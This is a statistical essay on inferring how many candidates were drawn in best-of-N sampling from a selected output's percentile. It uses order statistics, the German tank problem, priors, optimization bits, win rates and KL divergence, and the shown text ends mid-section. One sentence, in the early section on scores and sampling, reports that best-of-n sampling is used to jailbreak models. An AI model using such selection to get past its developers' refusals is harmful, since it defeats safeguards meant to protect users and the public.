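# Estimating selection pressure from observed outputs with order statistics

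## The problem: one output, a null distribution and an unknown number of candidates

Some processes draw many candidates, score each one and show only the best. The winner's score is unusually high compared with those of unselected outputs from the same source, and an observer can use how high it is to estimate roughly how many candidates there were. That number measures selection pressure, meaning how much searching produced the result. The problem has no settled name. Statisticians were writing about a version of it by the early 1960s, and other parts of it come from extreme-value theory, meta-analysis, finance, physics and machine learning.

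Suppose a language model answers a question, and the answer scores better than 99% of the base model's answers to that question. The base model is the standard of comparison, and its answers are taken without selection. Someone may have drawn about 100 answers from it and kept the best. The answer may also be a single lucky draw, which had a 1% chance of scoring this well, or it may come from a better model that routinely gives answers this good. Order statistics work fairly well for weighing luck against search, but poorly for distinguishing search from a better model.

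The better model is a realistic possibility. *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (Wang and Ying, 2026) compared an image generator with versions of it improved by reinforcement learning. On a benchmark of difficult prompts, single images from one improved version averaged 0.235, against 0.180 for the original, but the best of four images from the original averaged 0.337. So an image that looks good by the original's standards could be the improved model's first try or the original's best of several, and nobody could tell which from the score alone. At 128 images per prompt, the original was ahead of the improved version, 0.685 to 0.666.

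### Scores, reward models and best-of-N sampling

A score is any number that ranks outputs, with higher meaning better. The null distribution, F, is the distribution of scores without selection, so F(x) is the share of unselected outputs scoring below x. For an observed output with score x, the percentile is u = F(x), and the tail probability is p = 1 − u, the share of unselected outputs that score at least x. In the example, u is 0.99 and p is 0.01. An order statistic is the value at a given rank in a sorted sample, and the relevant one here is the maximum.

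For language models the score usually comes from a reward model. Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, define it as a function that takes a prompt and a response and gives back a number, higher for preferable responses to the same prompt. The number may stand for what people like, or for correctness in mathematics and code. Developers select on it because single answers are uneven: one draw breaks a safety rule or botches a calculation that the next draw gets right, and a reward model can pick out the good draw without a person reading them all. (Whether the winners are really better, or only higher-scoring, is a separate question.)

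The simplest selection method is best-of-N sampling, which draws N independent responses to one prompt from one model, scores them all, and returns the one with the highest score. With N = 1 this is ordinary sampling. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists some of its uses: the developers of Llama 2 fine-tuned their model on best-of-n outputs, other researchers use it for jailbreaking (getting a model to give answers its developers meant it to refuse), and it is a strong baseline in research on using more computation at answer time. The person who receives the answer sees one response, and the procedure does not include N with it.

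N need not be fixed in advance. Jacobson and colleagues review several methods that keep drawing until a response is good enough, and add one that draws a first batch and then decides whether a second is worth the cost and the wait. The number of draws in these methods depends on the scores, so the distribution for a fixed N does not apply unchanged.

### Why the best of N follows F(x)^N

The derivation takes a couple of lines, which the university course notes *Maxima and minima* set out. The highest of N scores is at or below x exactly when every one of the N scores is at or below x. Each of them is, with probability F(x). The draws are independent, so the probabilities multiply:

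P(best of N ≤ x) = F(x)^N

One die shows 4 or less with probability 4/6, so the higher of two dice shows 4 or less with probability (4/6)² = 16/36. Counting gives the same number, since both dice show 4 or less in 16 of the 36 possible pairs.

Now replace the score by its percentile. An unselected output is as likely to land in any one hundredth of the null as in any other, so its percentile is uniform between 0 and 1, and the law becomes

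P(percentile of the best of N ≤ u) = u^N

This result does not depend on F. del Castillo and Puig (2025), in *Evaluating probabilities without model risk*, prove it for any continuous distribution. As a corollary, they show that for almost any n, the best of n lands in the top 1/n of the null about 63% of the time, in the top 3/n about 95% and in the top 5/n about 99.3%. Wang and Ying use the same law under its standard name, the Beta(N, 1) distribution, which has mean N/(N + 1).

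A little arithmetic with u^N already goes some way towards answering the opening question.

| Candidates drawn | Average percentile of the best | Chance that it beats 99% of the null | Chance that it lands between 98.5% and 99.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 90.9% | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 63.4% | 38.5% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | over 99.99% | 0.7% |

An output near the 99th percentile of the null distribution would be surprising if it were a single draw. It would also be surprising as the best of 1,000 draws, because the best of that many is nearly always higher. A candidate count, N, of about 100 fits best, but 10 is also plausible, so any estimate of N from one output needs a wide interval.

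Luck is a somewhat more plausible explanation than the 1% in the table suggests. A model with no selection gives an answer this good about once in a hundred tries, so a critic who reads a few hundred transcripts and reports the most suspicious one will probably find such an answer through their own selection.

### What percentiles remove

Raw scores are much less convenient than percentiles, because the height of a maximum depends on the shape of the distribution as well as on N. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives the average best of 100 draws from a normal distribution as 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the average best of 200 as only 2.75. The average best of 100 would be about 1.70 standard deviations above the mean if the null were uniform, and about 4.19 if it were exponential. An observer who saw a score 4.19 standard deviations above the mean and assumed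 a normal null would call it a one-in-70,000 event, even though it is the average best of just 100 draws from the fatter-tailed exponential. The average percentile of the best of 100 is 100/101 under all three distributions.

Pääkkönen (2019), in *Fenton-Wilkinson Order Statistics and German Tanks*, uses the general form of this fact to predict teams' places in an orienteering relay. Any order statistic, from any distribution, behaves like the corresponding order statistic of uniform draws after conversion through the quantile function, the inverse of F. The shape of F therefore affects only the conversion between percentiles and scores, but turning x into u still requires knowing F well enough.

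Reward models give a further reason to work in percentiles. Developers train preference reward models on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so, as Jacobson and colleagues point out, the raw scores are not comparable across prompts, models or reward functions. Percentiles are comparable because a percentile is always the chance that a fresh draw from the model would score lower. The training method in *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (2024), which fine-tunes a model to approximate best-of-N sampling, also uses rewards only through F, so changing the reward scale has no effect as long as the ranking stays the same.

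Some of this fails when scores can tie. If a model passes a pass-or-fail test half the time, the best of ten responses passes 99.9% of the time and the best of 1,000 almost always passes, so a pass barely helps to distinguish ten candidates from 1,000. Beirami and colleagues rule out ties by assuming that every response has a different reward. *BOND* (2024) derives the exact probabilities without that assumption. If a is the share of the null distribution at or below x, and b is the share strictly below x, the winner has score x with probability a^N − b^N. Responses tied at x split that probability in proportion to how often the base model gives them. This correction can matter a lot for unit tests and multiple-choice questions, but it hardly matters for long answers with finely graded rewards.

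### Five assumptions behind an implied N

The implied N is the number of candidates that an observer estimates from the outputs alone. It rests on five assumptions.

1. The observer knows the score that did the selecting. If the selector used some other score, the winner may look quite ordinary and the search goes unnoticed.
2. The observer knows the null far into its upper tail, at least as far out as the observed output. Otherwise p is an extrapolation, and N with it. As del Castillo and Puig note, methods that rely on order statistics alone give no information beyond the observed sample.
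3. The candidates are independent. Near-copies of one answer add to the count but hardly to the search, so the implied N comes out below the number drawn.
4. The candidates come from the null. If they come from a better model, the observer mistakes quality for quantity.
5. The process returns the best candidate. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes a variant that picks the returned candidate at random instead of always taking the top one, and an observer who does not know this will tend to put N too low.

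Someone inside the company that ran the search could check all five from the logs, but could also read N directly from them, so the method is for people outside the company. They can estimate the null distribution by sampling the base model, if they have access to it, but they have to take much of the rest on trust.

### How this differs from the German tank problem

This problem is closely related to the German tank problem, but the known and unknown quantities are swapped.

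During the Second World War, Allied analysts in London estimated German production from the serial numbers on captured equipment. France (2026) explains the reasoning in *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent*. Suppose the tanks are numbered from 1 to N, the Allies capture k of them at random, and the highest captured number is m. The m − k uncaptured numbers below m fall into k gaps, counting the one below the smallest captured number, so the average gap is (m − k)/k. The gap above m should be about as long, so the estimate of N is m + (m − k)/k, or m(1 + 1/k) − 1. In an exercise from LibreTexts' *Order Statistics*, five captured tanks are numbered 3, 27, 51, 65 and 82, which gives an estimate of 97.4. *Lessons from the German Tank Problem* (Clark, Gonye and Miller, 2021) extends the method to numbering that does not start at 1.

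The method worked well in practice, though not perfectly. For August 1942, the statisticians estimated monthly production at 327 tanks, while the conventional intelligence estimate was 1,550. German records, which the Allies examined after the war, showed 342. For June 1940, the statistical estimate was 169 and the true figure was 122, a sizeable error, but the conventional intelligence estimate was 1,000.

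The tank analysts knew the size of their sample, because they had the tanks, and wanted the upper limit of the population. With a selected answer the observer knows the population, which is F, and wants the size of the sample. France's own application makes the symmetry easy to see. A robot looking for the source of a smell takes k readings, treats them as uniform between zero and an unknown maximum C, and so has

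P(highest reading ≤ x) = (x/C)^k

This is the same power law as u^N. The robot knows the exponent and must estimate C, which is part of the base, whereas the observer of a selected answer knows the base u and must estimate the exponent N. France's warning about correlated readings also applies here. A slow sensor registers the same puff of scent several times, so the raw count overstates the number of independent readings.

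The tank analysts could reduce their error by capturing more tanks, since the standard deviation of their estimate is roughly N/k for k captured tanks. Someone with a single selected answer sees only the maximum and not the other N − 1 candidates. To learn more, they need more selected answers, each the best of a new set of candidates.

A less famous paper, Johnson's *Inferences on Sample Size* (1971), comes much closer to the present question. Johnson takes the population distribution as known, converts each value to its percentile, and estimates the original size of samples that have lost some of their extreme values. He also tests whether a sample is complete, which for a single surviving value means testing whether any others were discarded. The test becomes much more powerful with several samples. When four values survive out of six, with both losses at one end, Johnson's one-sided test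 at the 5% level detects the loss 29% of the time from one sample, 56% from two and about 87% from four. These figures apply only when the population distribution is known. Where its form is partly unknown, Johnson wrote, "useful results can hardly be expected from a single sample", even a large one.

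## Estimating N when the null distribution is known

If all five assumptions hold, the observer knows the null distribution exactly, and each output is the best of N independent draws from it. Chance is then the only source of error in the estimate of N. This error is very large with one output and falls to a modest level with fifty.

### One output

The winner's percentile follows the law u^N, which has N as an exponent. Taking logarithms brings it down. Let T = −ln u, which is zero at the very top of the null and grows as the output becomes more ordinary. T exceeds t exactly when u is below e^(−t), so

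P(T > t) = (e^(−t))^N = e^(−Nt)

This is the exponential distribution with rate N, which also describes the wait for the next event when events arrive at random, N per unit of time on average. Its mean is 1/N. At high percentiles, T nearly equals the tail probability p. For example, at u = 0.99, T is 0.01005 and p is 0.01.

The probability density of the observed T is N·e^(−NT). As a function of N, this is largest at N = 1/T, so 1/T is the maximum-likelihood estimate. At u = 0.99 the estimate is 99.5. The rougher estimate 1/p gives 100, and the two differ by about half a candidate at any high percentile.

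Large errors in this estimate are mostly overestimates. It is at least five times too high 18% of the time, but at least five times too low only 0.7% of the time. It is at least 100 times too high for about one output in 100, and at least 1,000 times too high for about one in 1,000. Errors ten times larger are about ten times rarer, so each tenfold range of errors adds about the same amount to the average. There are infinitely many such ranges, so the expected value of 1/T is infinite. An average of 1/T over many outputs therefore depends mostly on the few with the smallest T.

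A simple correction is 0.69/T, where 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. This estimate is median-unbiased, meaning it is too high half the time and too low half the time, whereas 1/T is too high 63% of the time. At u = 0.99 the estimate is 69, because the best of 69 draws has an even chance of beating 99% of the null.

The product N·T has the same distribution for every N. It lies between 0.0253 and 3.689 with probability 95%, so dividing both limits by T gives a 95% confidence interval for N. The interval runs from 2.5 to 367 at u = 0.99, and from 25 to about 3,700 at u = 0.999. Because T cancels, the upper end is always 3.689/0.0253 ≈ 146 times the lower end, so a more extreme output moves the interval up without narrowing it.

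A better-chosen interval doesn't help much. Statisticians have studied distributions of the form F(x)^θ, with θ > 0, as the proportional reversed hazard family, and Seo and Kim's *Note on the family of proportional reversed hazard distributions* derives exact intervals of the shortest possible length for it. With one output at u = 0.99, the shortest 95% interval for N based on N·T runs from 0 to 298. It is shorter because its lower limit drops to 0, but an observer needs a higher one to rule out a single lucky draw. Choosing the limits to minimise their ratio instead still leaves the upper limit about 112 times the lower.

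A single output roughly determines the order of magnitude of N. The standard deviation of ln(1/T) is 1.28, which corresponds to a factor of 3.6 in either direction.

### Several outputs with the same N

Suppose the observer has m outputs, each the best of its own N candidates. The sum S of their T values follows a gamma distribution, which describes the wait for the m-th random event instead of the first. S contains all the information about N that the m percentiles do.

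The maximum-likelihood estimate is m/S, which averages N·m/(m − 1) and so runs slightly high. Replacing m by m − 1 removes the bias:

estimate of N = (m − 1)/S, with standard error N/√(m − 2)

The same estimator follows from a general formula in *On unbiased estimators for functions of the rate parameter* (2025), which covers any power of an exponential rate as long as the power is smaller than the number of observations. The rate itself is the first power, so estimating it this way requires at least two observations. With one output, the formula gives an unbiased estimate of √N but not of N, and no function of a single T averages exactly N for every N.

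For five made-up outputs at percentiles of 94, 97, 98.8, 99.5 and 99.9, the T values add up to S = 0.110, so the estimate of N is 4/0.110, or about 36, with a 95% interval from 15 to 93. Averaging the five values of 1/p would have given 267, because the output at 99.9 has a value of 1,000. The weakest output, at the 94th percentile, contributes more than half of S. If whoever supplied the outputs had left it out without saying so, the estimate would have risen to 62. An observer estimating N should therefore worry more about missing weak outputs than about missing strong ones.

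The table below shows how quickly the error falls. The intervals assume that T averages 0.01005, its value at the 99th percentile.

| Outputs | Standard error, as a share of N | 95% interval for N | Upper end divided by lower end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no finite value | 2.5 to 367 | 146 |
| 3 | 100% | 21 to 240 | 11.7 |
| 6 | 50% | 37 to 193 | 5.3 |
| 27 | 20% | 66 to 140 | 2.1 |
| 102 | 10% | 81 to 120 | 1.5 |

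The first few outputs reduce the uncertainty most, and even a second one shrinks the factor of 146 to 23. After that, the error follows the usual square-root law, so halving it takes about four times as many outputs. No unbiased estimator can have a standard error below N/√m, which leaves little room for a better method. The number of outputs needed for a given relative error doesn't depend on N. 27 outputs give a 20% error whether N is 10 or 10,000, as long as the observer knows the null distribution accurately that far into its tail.

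A botany problem in which N is roughly known and the mean of the distribution is unknown helps to explain why estimating N takes so many outputs. *Using the sample maximum to estimate the parameters of the underlying distribution* (Capaldi and Kolba, 2019) estimates the average length of a plant's pollen tubes from the length of the longest tube and the approximate number of tubes. In one group of nine plants, which averaged 933 tubes each, the longest tubes averaged 2.778 mm after 24 hours. If tube lengths follow an exponential distribution, which fitted the data well, the average longest of n tubes is the mean length times 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n. That sum is about 7.4 for n = 933, so the estimated mean length is 0.375 mm, with a standard error of 0.022 mm, or 6%.

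If Capaldi and Kolba had known the mean tube length, they could have estimated the number of tubes from the same nine plants with a standard error of 38%. The expected length of the longest tube grows only like the logarithm of the number of tubes, so doubling the number makes the longest one about 9% longer. Small chance variations in the longest lengths therefore change the estimated number a lot.

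### When N varies between outputs

In a real system, N may vary between outputs. A developer might use a larger N for difficult prompts, or use best-of-N sampling for only some customers. Each T then has mean 1/N for its own N, and the average T estimates the average of 1/N. *Parametric inference for proportional (reverse) hazard rate models with nomination sampling* (2015) gives the matching result for the F(x)^θ family. When F is known, the average of −ln F is the maximum-likelihood estimator of 1/θ, and it is unbiased.

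When N varies, m/S converges to the harmonic mean of the Ns, which can be far below the ordinary mean. If half the outputs are the best of 1,000 and half the best of 10, the harmonic mean is about 20 and the ordinary mean is 505. If half are the best of 100 and half had no selection, the implied N is about 2, and an observer who reports only that number misses that half the outputs were each chosen from 100 candidates.

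The individual percentiles reveal the mixture. In the last example, about 49% of the outputs are above the 97th percentile of the null, compared with the 6% expected if N were always 2. A quicker check is to compare the standard deviation of T with its mean. The two are equal when N is constant, because T is then exponentially distributed. In both mixtures the standard deviation is about 1.7 times the mean, and a ratio that large over several dozen outputs is good evidence that N was not constant.

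Sometimes the observer knows the ratios between the values of N but not the values themselves, for example that one group of prompts got four times as many candidates as the other. Multiplying the T values in the group with more candidates by four puts all the outputs on one scale, and the formulas for constant N then apply with no loss of precision. Researchers use the same method in nomination sampling, where they know the size of each set but measure only its highest or lowest member. According to *Parametric inference for proportional (reverse) hazard rate models with nomination sampling*, an estimator that uses only the highest member of each set can have the same variance as one from an ordinary sample of the same size.

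### Seeing the runners-up

An observer sometimes sees several of the best outputs, such as the five best answers a system lists or the ten best images a developer publishes from one run. Johnson did the classical work on this case, starting with *Estimation of Sample Size* in 1962 and extending the methods to several samples by 1971. Johnson states the results for the smallest values in a sample, but they also hold for the largest.

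Let Y be the tail probability of the r-th best candidate. del Castillo and Puig give the percentile at any rank as a beta distribution, and from that distribution the average of 1/Y is N/(r − 1). Johnson's estimator follows at once:

estimate of N = (r − 1)/Y, with variance N(N − r + 1)/(r − 2)

If the fifth-best answer is at the 95th percentile, Y is 0.05 and the estimate is 4/0.05 = 80. The 95% interval runs from about 34 to about 200, so its ends differ by a factor of six instead of 146.

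Runners-up help so much because they reduce the effect of chance on the estimate. The tail probabilities of all N candidates fall at random between 0 and 1, and near zero the gaps between neighbouring points are approximately independent exponential variables with mean 1/N. The winner gives only the first gap, which could easily be very short or very long. Y is the sum of the first r gaps, so short and long gaps partly cancel. For large N, Johnson's standard error is close to N/√(r − 2), which is what r separate winners would give. The five best of one batch are therefore about as informative about N as the winners of five batches, and they require one query instead of five.

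Once Y is known, the better candidates add no information about N, because the r − 1 points below Y are uniformly distributed between 0 and Y whatever N is. In a list of the top ten, the estimate of N therefore depends only on the tenth entry, and an exceptional first entry is not extra evidence of a large search.

When the visible candidates are a large share of the total, the estimate is more precise than the square-root rule implies. With ten of 15 values visible, the variance is 11.25, so the standard error is 3.4, or 22% of N, compared with 35% under the rule.

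Johnson also compared (r − 1)/Y with maximum likelihood. For four visible values out of 15, the maximum-likelihood estimate is too high by 4.5 on average, and its mean squared error is about 180, twice the 90 for (r − 1)/Y. The theoretical lower bound for an unbiased estimator is about 45, so even (r − 1)/Y is not fully efficient.

With several batches, Johnson averages the separate estimates. Batches with more visible values should get more weight, but equal weights are nearly as good. For two batches with five and four visible values, they raise the variance by only about 4%. When each batch has few visible values, a single combined estimate is better than an average. If the top four values are visible in each of four large batches, averaging gives a standard error of 35%. Dividing 15 (the 16 visible values less one) by the sum of the four Y values reduces it to 27%. If only the winner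 of each batch is visible, averaging Johnson's estimates is useless because r − 1 is zero, but the combined estimate still works.

Some search programs print a line whenever they find a new best, so their output shows the number of records, meaning draws that beat everything before them. *On the estimation of the unknown sample size* (Moreno Rebollo, Barranco Chamorro and colleagues, 1996) gives an unbiased estimator of N from that count alone. If R is the number of records, counting the first draw as one, then 2^R − 1 averages exactly N. The estimator doesn't require knowing the null, because the number of records depends only on the order of the draws. But at N = 100 there are about five records on average, and the standard deviation of the estimate is about 408, so the count by itself is hardly usable. *Estimation of the sample size n based on record values* (Barranco-Chamorro, Moreno-Rebollo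 and colleagues, 2015) develops maximum-likelihood methods that use the values of the records as well as their number.

### Testing a stated N

Often the observer has a claim to check, such as a developer's statement that four sample outputs are the only four the model produced. Johnson's tests of whether a sample is complete fit this situation exactly.

To test whether someone dropped the worst outputs from a single sample, the observer uses only the lowest remaining value. If four outputs remain and none were dropped, the lowest will exceed 52.7% of the null distribution only 5% of the time. If it exceeds more than that, the observer rejects the claim that none were dropped at the 5% level. Johnson shows that this kind of test is uniformly most powerful, meaning that no other test with the same false-alarm rate detects this kind of loss more often, however many outputs are missing.

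Johnson also gives a general-purpose test for an observer who doesn't know which end of the sample lost values. The table compares its power with that of the one-sided test.

| Values kept | One-sided test, one sample | One-sided test, four samples | General test, one sample | General test, four samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 6 | 29% | 87% | 17% | 53% |
| 4 of 10 | 78% | over 99.9% | 47% | 99% |
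| 10 of 12 | 36% | 92% | 24% | 68% |
| 10 of 16 | 91% | over 99.9% | 73% | over 99.9% |

The general test is conservative, which reduces its power a good deal. Someone who suspects best-of-N sampling has no reason to use it, because the missing candidates all rank below the winner.

The test works just as well for a stated N above the number of visible values. Suppose a developer says that every answer is the best of four, and the observer has five answers. If the claim is true, their T values should add up to about 1.25, and the observer can reject it at the 5% level if the sum is below 0.49. With five answers, the test rejects the claim 89% of the time if the true N is 16, but only 36% of the time if it is 8. Ten answers raise the latter figure to 64%.

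All of this assumes that the observer measures the score the selector used. *Extreme Sample Censoring Problems with Multivariate Data* (Johnson, 1980) covers the harder case in which selection acts on one variable and the observer sees only a related one. Most of the mathematics becomes unmanageable, so Johnson worked it out for one convenient joint distribution, in which the correlation between the two variables is at most 1/3, and did not claim that the results hold for others. One of the simpler tests in the paper adds up the observed percentiles and checks whether the total is too high. It requires knowing the direction of the relationship but not its strength.

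At the strongest correlation that distribution allows, the best of 100 outputs on the hidden score has an average percentile of 66.3% on the visible score, and the best of 1,000 has an average of 66.6%. An unselected output averages 50%, so about 20 outputs would usually be enough to detect selection. Distinguishing N = 100 from N = 1,000 would take tens of thousands of outputs.

### What a prior adds

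One output contains so little data that it makes sense to consider what the observer believed beforehand. A Bayesian multiplies the prior probability of each N by its likelihood, then rescales the results into a posterior. A natural starting point is a prior proportional to 1/N, which treats every doubling of N as equally probable. Harold Jeffreys's standard method for choosing an uninformative prior gives the same prior here.

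Multiplying the likelihood N·e^(−NT) by the prior 1/N gives e^(−NT), so the posterior for N is exponential with mean 1/T. At u = 0.99, the mean is 99.5, the median is 69, and the central 95% of the posterior runs from 2.5 to 367. These are the same numbers as before, but now N has a 95% probability of lying in that range, given the prior. If N is restricted to whole numbers, the posterior is geometric with a mean of exactly 1/p = 100, and the posterior probability that N = 1 is exactly p, or 1%.

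Other priors give quite different answers for one output. The table compares three of them for a single output at the 99th percentile and for fifty outputs with the same average T.

| Prior probability of N | Posterior mean, one output | Posterior mean, fifty outputs |
|---|---|---|
| the same for every N | 199 | 101.5 |
| proportional to 1/N | 100 | 99.5 |
| proportional to 1/N² | 21.5 | 97.5 |

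With one output, the posterior mean of N varies ninefold across priors that all look fairly reasonable, but with fifty outputs it varies by only 4%, well below the standard error of about 14%.

Knowledge about the selector is worth including in the prior. For example, if the observer is sure that nobody would generate more than 64 candidates per answer, truncating the 1/N prior at 64 lowers the posterior mean of N from 100 to 29.

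The prior matters most for judging whether any selection happened at all, because a prior proportional to 1/N gives no special weight to N = 1. Many observers would want to give it some, since many systems return their first answer. Suppose an observer thinks that 90% of outputs are single draws and spreads the other 10% over N from 2 to 1,000 in proportion to 1/N. After one output at the 99th percentile, the observer should still assign a 37% probability that the output was a single draw. A second output at the 99th percentile, from the same process, lowers this to about 2%.

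## Bits, win rates and KL divergence as measures of the same selection

People who measure selection seldom report it as the N in best-of-N sampling. Writers on AI risk have counted bits of optimization, developers report win rates (how often their system's answers beat the base model's), and researchers who compare alignment methods report KL divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. For exact best-of-N sampling without ties, each of these measures depends only on N, so a reader can convert any of them into N. For other optimizers, the three conversions give different values of N.

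### Optimization power in bits

The bit measure comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). It requires a preference ordering over outcomes and the probability of each outcome without the optimizer. The tail probability p is the sum of these probabilities over all outcomes at least as good as the actual one, and the optimization power is −log2 p bits. Yudkowsky uses a logarithm because the probabilities get so small. A result in the top quarter scores at least 2 bits, and a one-in-a-million result scores 19.9.

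An output at the 99th percentile has log2 100 = 6.64 bits, so it is tempting to assume that the best of N averages log2 N bits. The true average is higher. For an unselected output, p is uniform between 0 and 1, which makes −ln p an exponential variable with mean 1. The winner's −ln p is the largest of N such variables. Its average is the sum that appeared with the pollen tubes, 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/N, known as the harmonic number H_N. Dividing by ln 2 converts it to bits:

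average optimization power of the best of N = H_N / ln 2

An unselected output therefore averages 1.44 bits, not zero. The best of 100 outputs averages 7.48 bits, and for large N, the best of N averages about log2 N + 0.83 bits.

The same sum gives the spread. The largest of N exponential variables has the same distribution as a sum of N independent ones with means 1, 1/2, and so on down to 1/N, so its variance is 1 + 1/4 + ... + 1/N². The standard deviation is 1.44 bits for a single draw and approaches 1.85 bits for large N. An error of 1.85 bits corresponds to a factor of 3.6 in N, the same uncertainty found earlier for a single output.

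An observer with several outputs could estimate N by averaging their bits and finding the N for which H_N/ln 2 equals that average. For large N, this method needs about 64% more outputs than the estimator based on T = −ln u to reach the same precision, because averaging bits gives more weight to the luckiest outputs. The five made-up outputs in the previous section average 6.62 bits, which gives an N of about 55, while the estimator based on T gave 36.

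### Objections to the bit measure

Much of the argument about bits concerns the default distribution, meaning the probabilities of outcomes without the optimizer. Altair's *Mathematical Measures of Optimization Power* (2012) describes two readings of "without": the optimizer's matter could be missing from the world, or it could be there and do nothing. Both are hard to picture for evolution or a forest fire. One commenter suggested replacing the optimizer's output with random noise. For an AI whose only contact with the world is a network cable, the default would then give every possible signal the same probability. The objection was that random outputs can be very destructive, since a car with random controls jerks around and hits things, while a car with no driving ability stays where it is.

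MacDermott and Oldenziel's *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) treats the default as the observer's beliefs about what would happen without any action, or after some default action. A commenter objected that the score then depends on the observer's knowledge, since someone who knew everything about an optimizer would never be surprised by it. The reply was that surprise is measured against what the observer would expect without the optimizer. Suppose an observer thinks a messy room has a 1 in 2,048 chance of becoming tidy without a cleaning robot. If the robot tidies the room, it scores 11 bits, however well the observer understands the robot.

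I find this reply convincing as far as it goes, but it leaves the default itself to be worked out.

Another commenter thought this was most of the problem. A taco is easier to get in Berkeley than in a desert, and a sensible default has to reflect that before anyone can count bits.

For a language model, the problem is much smaller, because an observer can sample the base model to see what it produces without selection. The choice of base model still matters, because almost any fluent answer would score an enormous number of bits against random letters but perhaps only one or two against a good model. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about people, who give little credit for a solution that seems obvious to them, even if a chimpanzee would hardly ever find it. A number of bits is therefore hard to interpret unless its author names the null used to calculate it.

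Critics also object that bits don't measure how much better an outcome is. According to *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), we need not fear an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than the human one but only slightly better. Commenters attributed this to the problem being solved rather than to a fault in the measure. If half of all solutions are worth at least 0.99 out of 1, one bit of selection is enough to reach 0.99, and another 100 bits can add at most 0.01.

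MacDermott and Oldenziel tried to include the size of the improvement by weighting each outcome by how far its utility exceeds that of the worst outcome. This fails because adding an extremely bad outcome, even one with zero probability, can make the score arbitrarily low. Their follow-up, *Optimisation Measures* (2023), gives an example in which the original measure and expected utility rank two actions differently. Three outcomes, with utilities of 0, 3 and 4, are equally likely by default. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores 0.58 bits. A coin flip between the best and the worst has an expected utility of only 2 but averages 0.79 bits.

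The follow-up also shows that this is hard to fix. It lists six properties that a utility-based measure should have, such as rising whenever expected utility rises and being an average of scores for individual outcomes, and proves that only expected utility itself, suitably shifted and rescaled, has all six. Scott Garrabrant proposed a measure that gives up the averaging property. It is the smallest KL divergence from the default that achieves at least the same expected utility.

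Bits don't depend on the size of the improvement, which helps when estimating N, because the winner's percentile has the cumulative distribution u^N regardless of the score values. The 1.44 bits that an unselected output averages are also easy to remove. A comment on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* proposes subtracting the average number of bits that a distribution gets when it serves as its own default. For continuous scores that average is always 1.44 bits, so a single draw would average zero after the subtraction and the best of 100 would average 6.04.

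### Win rate against the base model

The win rate, w, is the probability that an output beats a fresh output from the base model on the same prompt, with a tie counting as half a win. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) argue that the win rate is often more meaningful than average reward. For open-ended tasks, human or AI judges usually say which of two answers they prefer, so there may be no true numerical reward to average.

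Beirami and colleagues give a short argument for its value under best-of-N sampling. Put the N candidates and the fresh output into one pool of N + 1 draws. All of them come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the highest, and the fresh output wins with probability 1/(N + 1). This gives

w = N/(N + 1), and so N = w/(1 − w)

The implied N is simply the odds of winning. A win rate of 80% implies an N of 4, and 90% implies 9.

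The same argument works when both systems select. If one returns the best of N draws and the other the best of M, the highest of the N + M draws belongs to the first system with probability N/(N + M). The best of 16 therefore beats the best of 4 80% of the time, as often as the best of 4 beats a single draw.

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons in which a player of strength a beats a player of strength b with probability a/(a + b). A best-of-N sampler has strength N. On the Elo scale used in chess, each doubling of N adds about 120 points, so a best-of-100 sampler is 800 points above the base model. Developers also use the Bradley–Terry model to train reward models, but in that case each response has its own strength and the judge's verdict is partly random. With best-of-N sampling, the higher-scoring response always wins, and the randomness comes from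 which responses each system draws.

An observer could fit this model to contests between several systems and get the ratios of their Ns without knowing the null distribution. The systems must all sample from the same base model and select on the score that decides the contests. If the base model is also a contestant, with its strength set to 1, the fit gives the Ns themselves.

However, one win or loss carries little information when N is large, because the estimate of N then depends almost entirely on counting rare losses. When N is about 100, the system loses only about one contest in 100. If each output faces one fresh base answer, the relative standard error of N after m contests is about (N + 1)/√(mN). Reducing this error to 20% takes about 100 contests when N is 1, 300 when it is 10 and 2,550 when it is 100. With a known null, 27 outputs were enough for the same precision at any N.

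Published win rates often don't fit the formula N/(N + 1), because the opponent is a different model. Sriraman and Block mention evaluations in the style of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares answers with those of a strong model such as GPT-4. The odds of winning then don't equal N, because they also depend on the difference in quality between the two models. The win rate also depends on the judge. If people decide the contests but a reward model did the selecting, the win rate will usually be below N/(N + 1), and the N inferred from it will be too low.

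Ties also lower the win rate. Beirami and colleagues prove that N/(N + 1) is an upper bound, and that the shortfall is at most (N − 1)δ/2, where δ is the probability of the base model's most likely response. If the base model gives the best possible answer half the time, selection cannot raise the win rate above 75%, because the fresh answer will tie half the time. An observer who inferred N from N/(N + 1) would then estimate at most 3, even if the developer had drawn a million candidates.

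### KL divergence

A comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* compares bits to p-values and raises an objection that leads to KL divergence. To judge whether an optimizer was at work, an observer should compare the probability of the actual outcome with and without optimization. The tail probability p doesn't make this comparison, because it also includes all better outcomes and assumes no optimization. If any optimizer would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence against optimization, even though an unoptimized process does that well only once in 1,024 tries.

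For best-of-N sampling, the right comparison is simple. The winner's percentile has density N·u^(N−1), while an unselected percentile has density 1, so the likelihood ratio is

N·u^(N−1)

*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves that the same ratio holds for whole responses when the reward is continuous. A response at reward quantile u is N·u^(N−1) times as likely to come from best-of-N sampling as from the base model. A response at the 99th percentile is therefore 37 times as likely under best-of-100 as under a single draw, but 23 times as likely under a single draw as under best-of-1,000.

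The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio when the outputs really do come from best-of-N sampling. It equals ln N plus N − 1 times the average of ln u. Since T = −ln u has mean 1/N, the average of ln u is −1/N, and therefore

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

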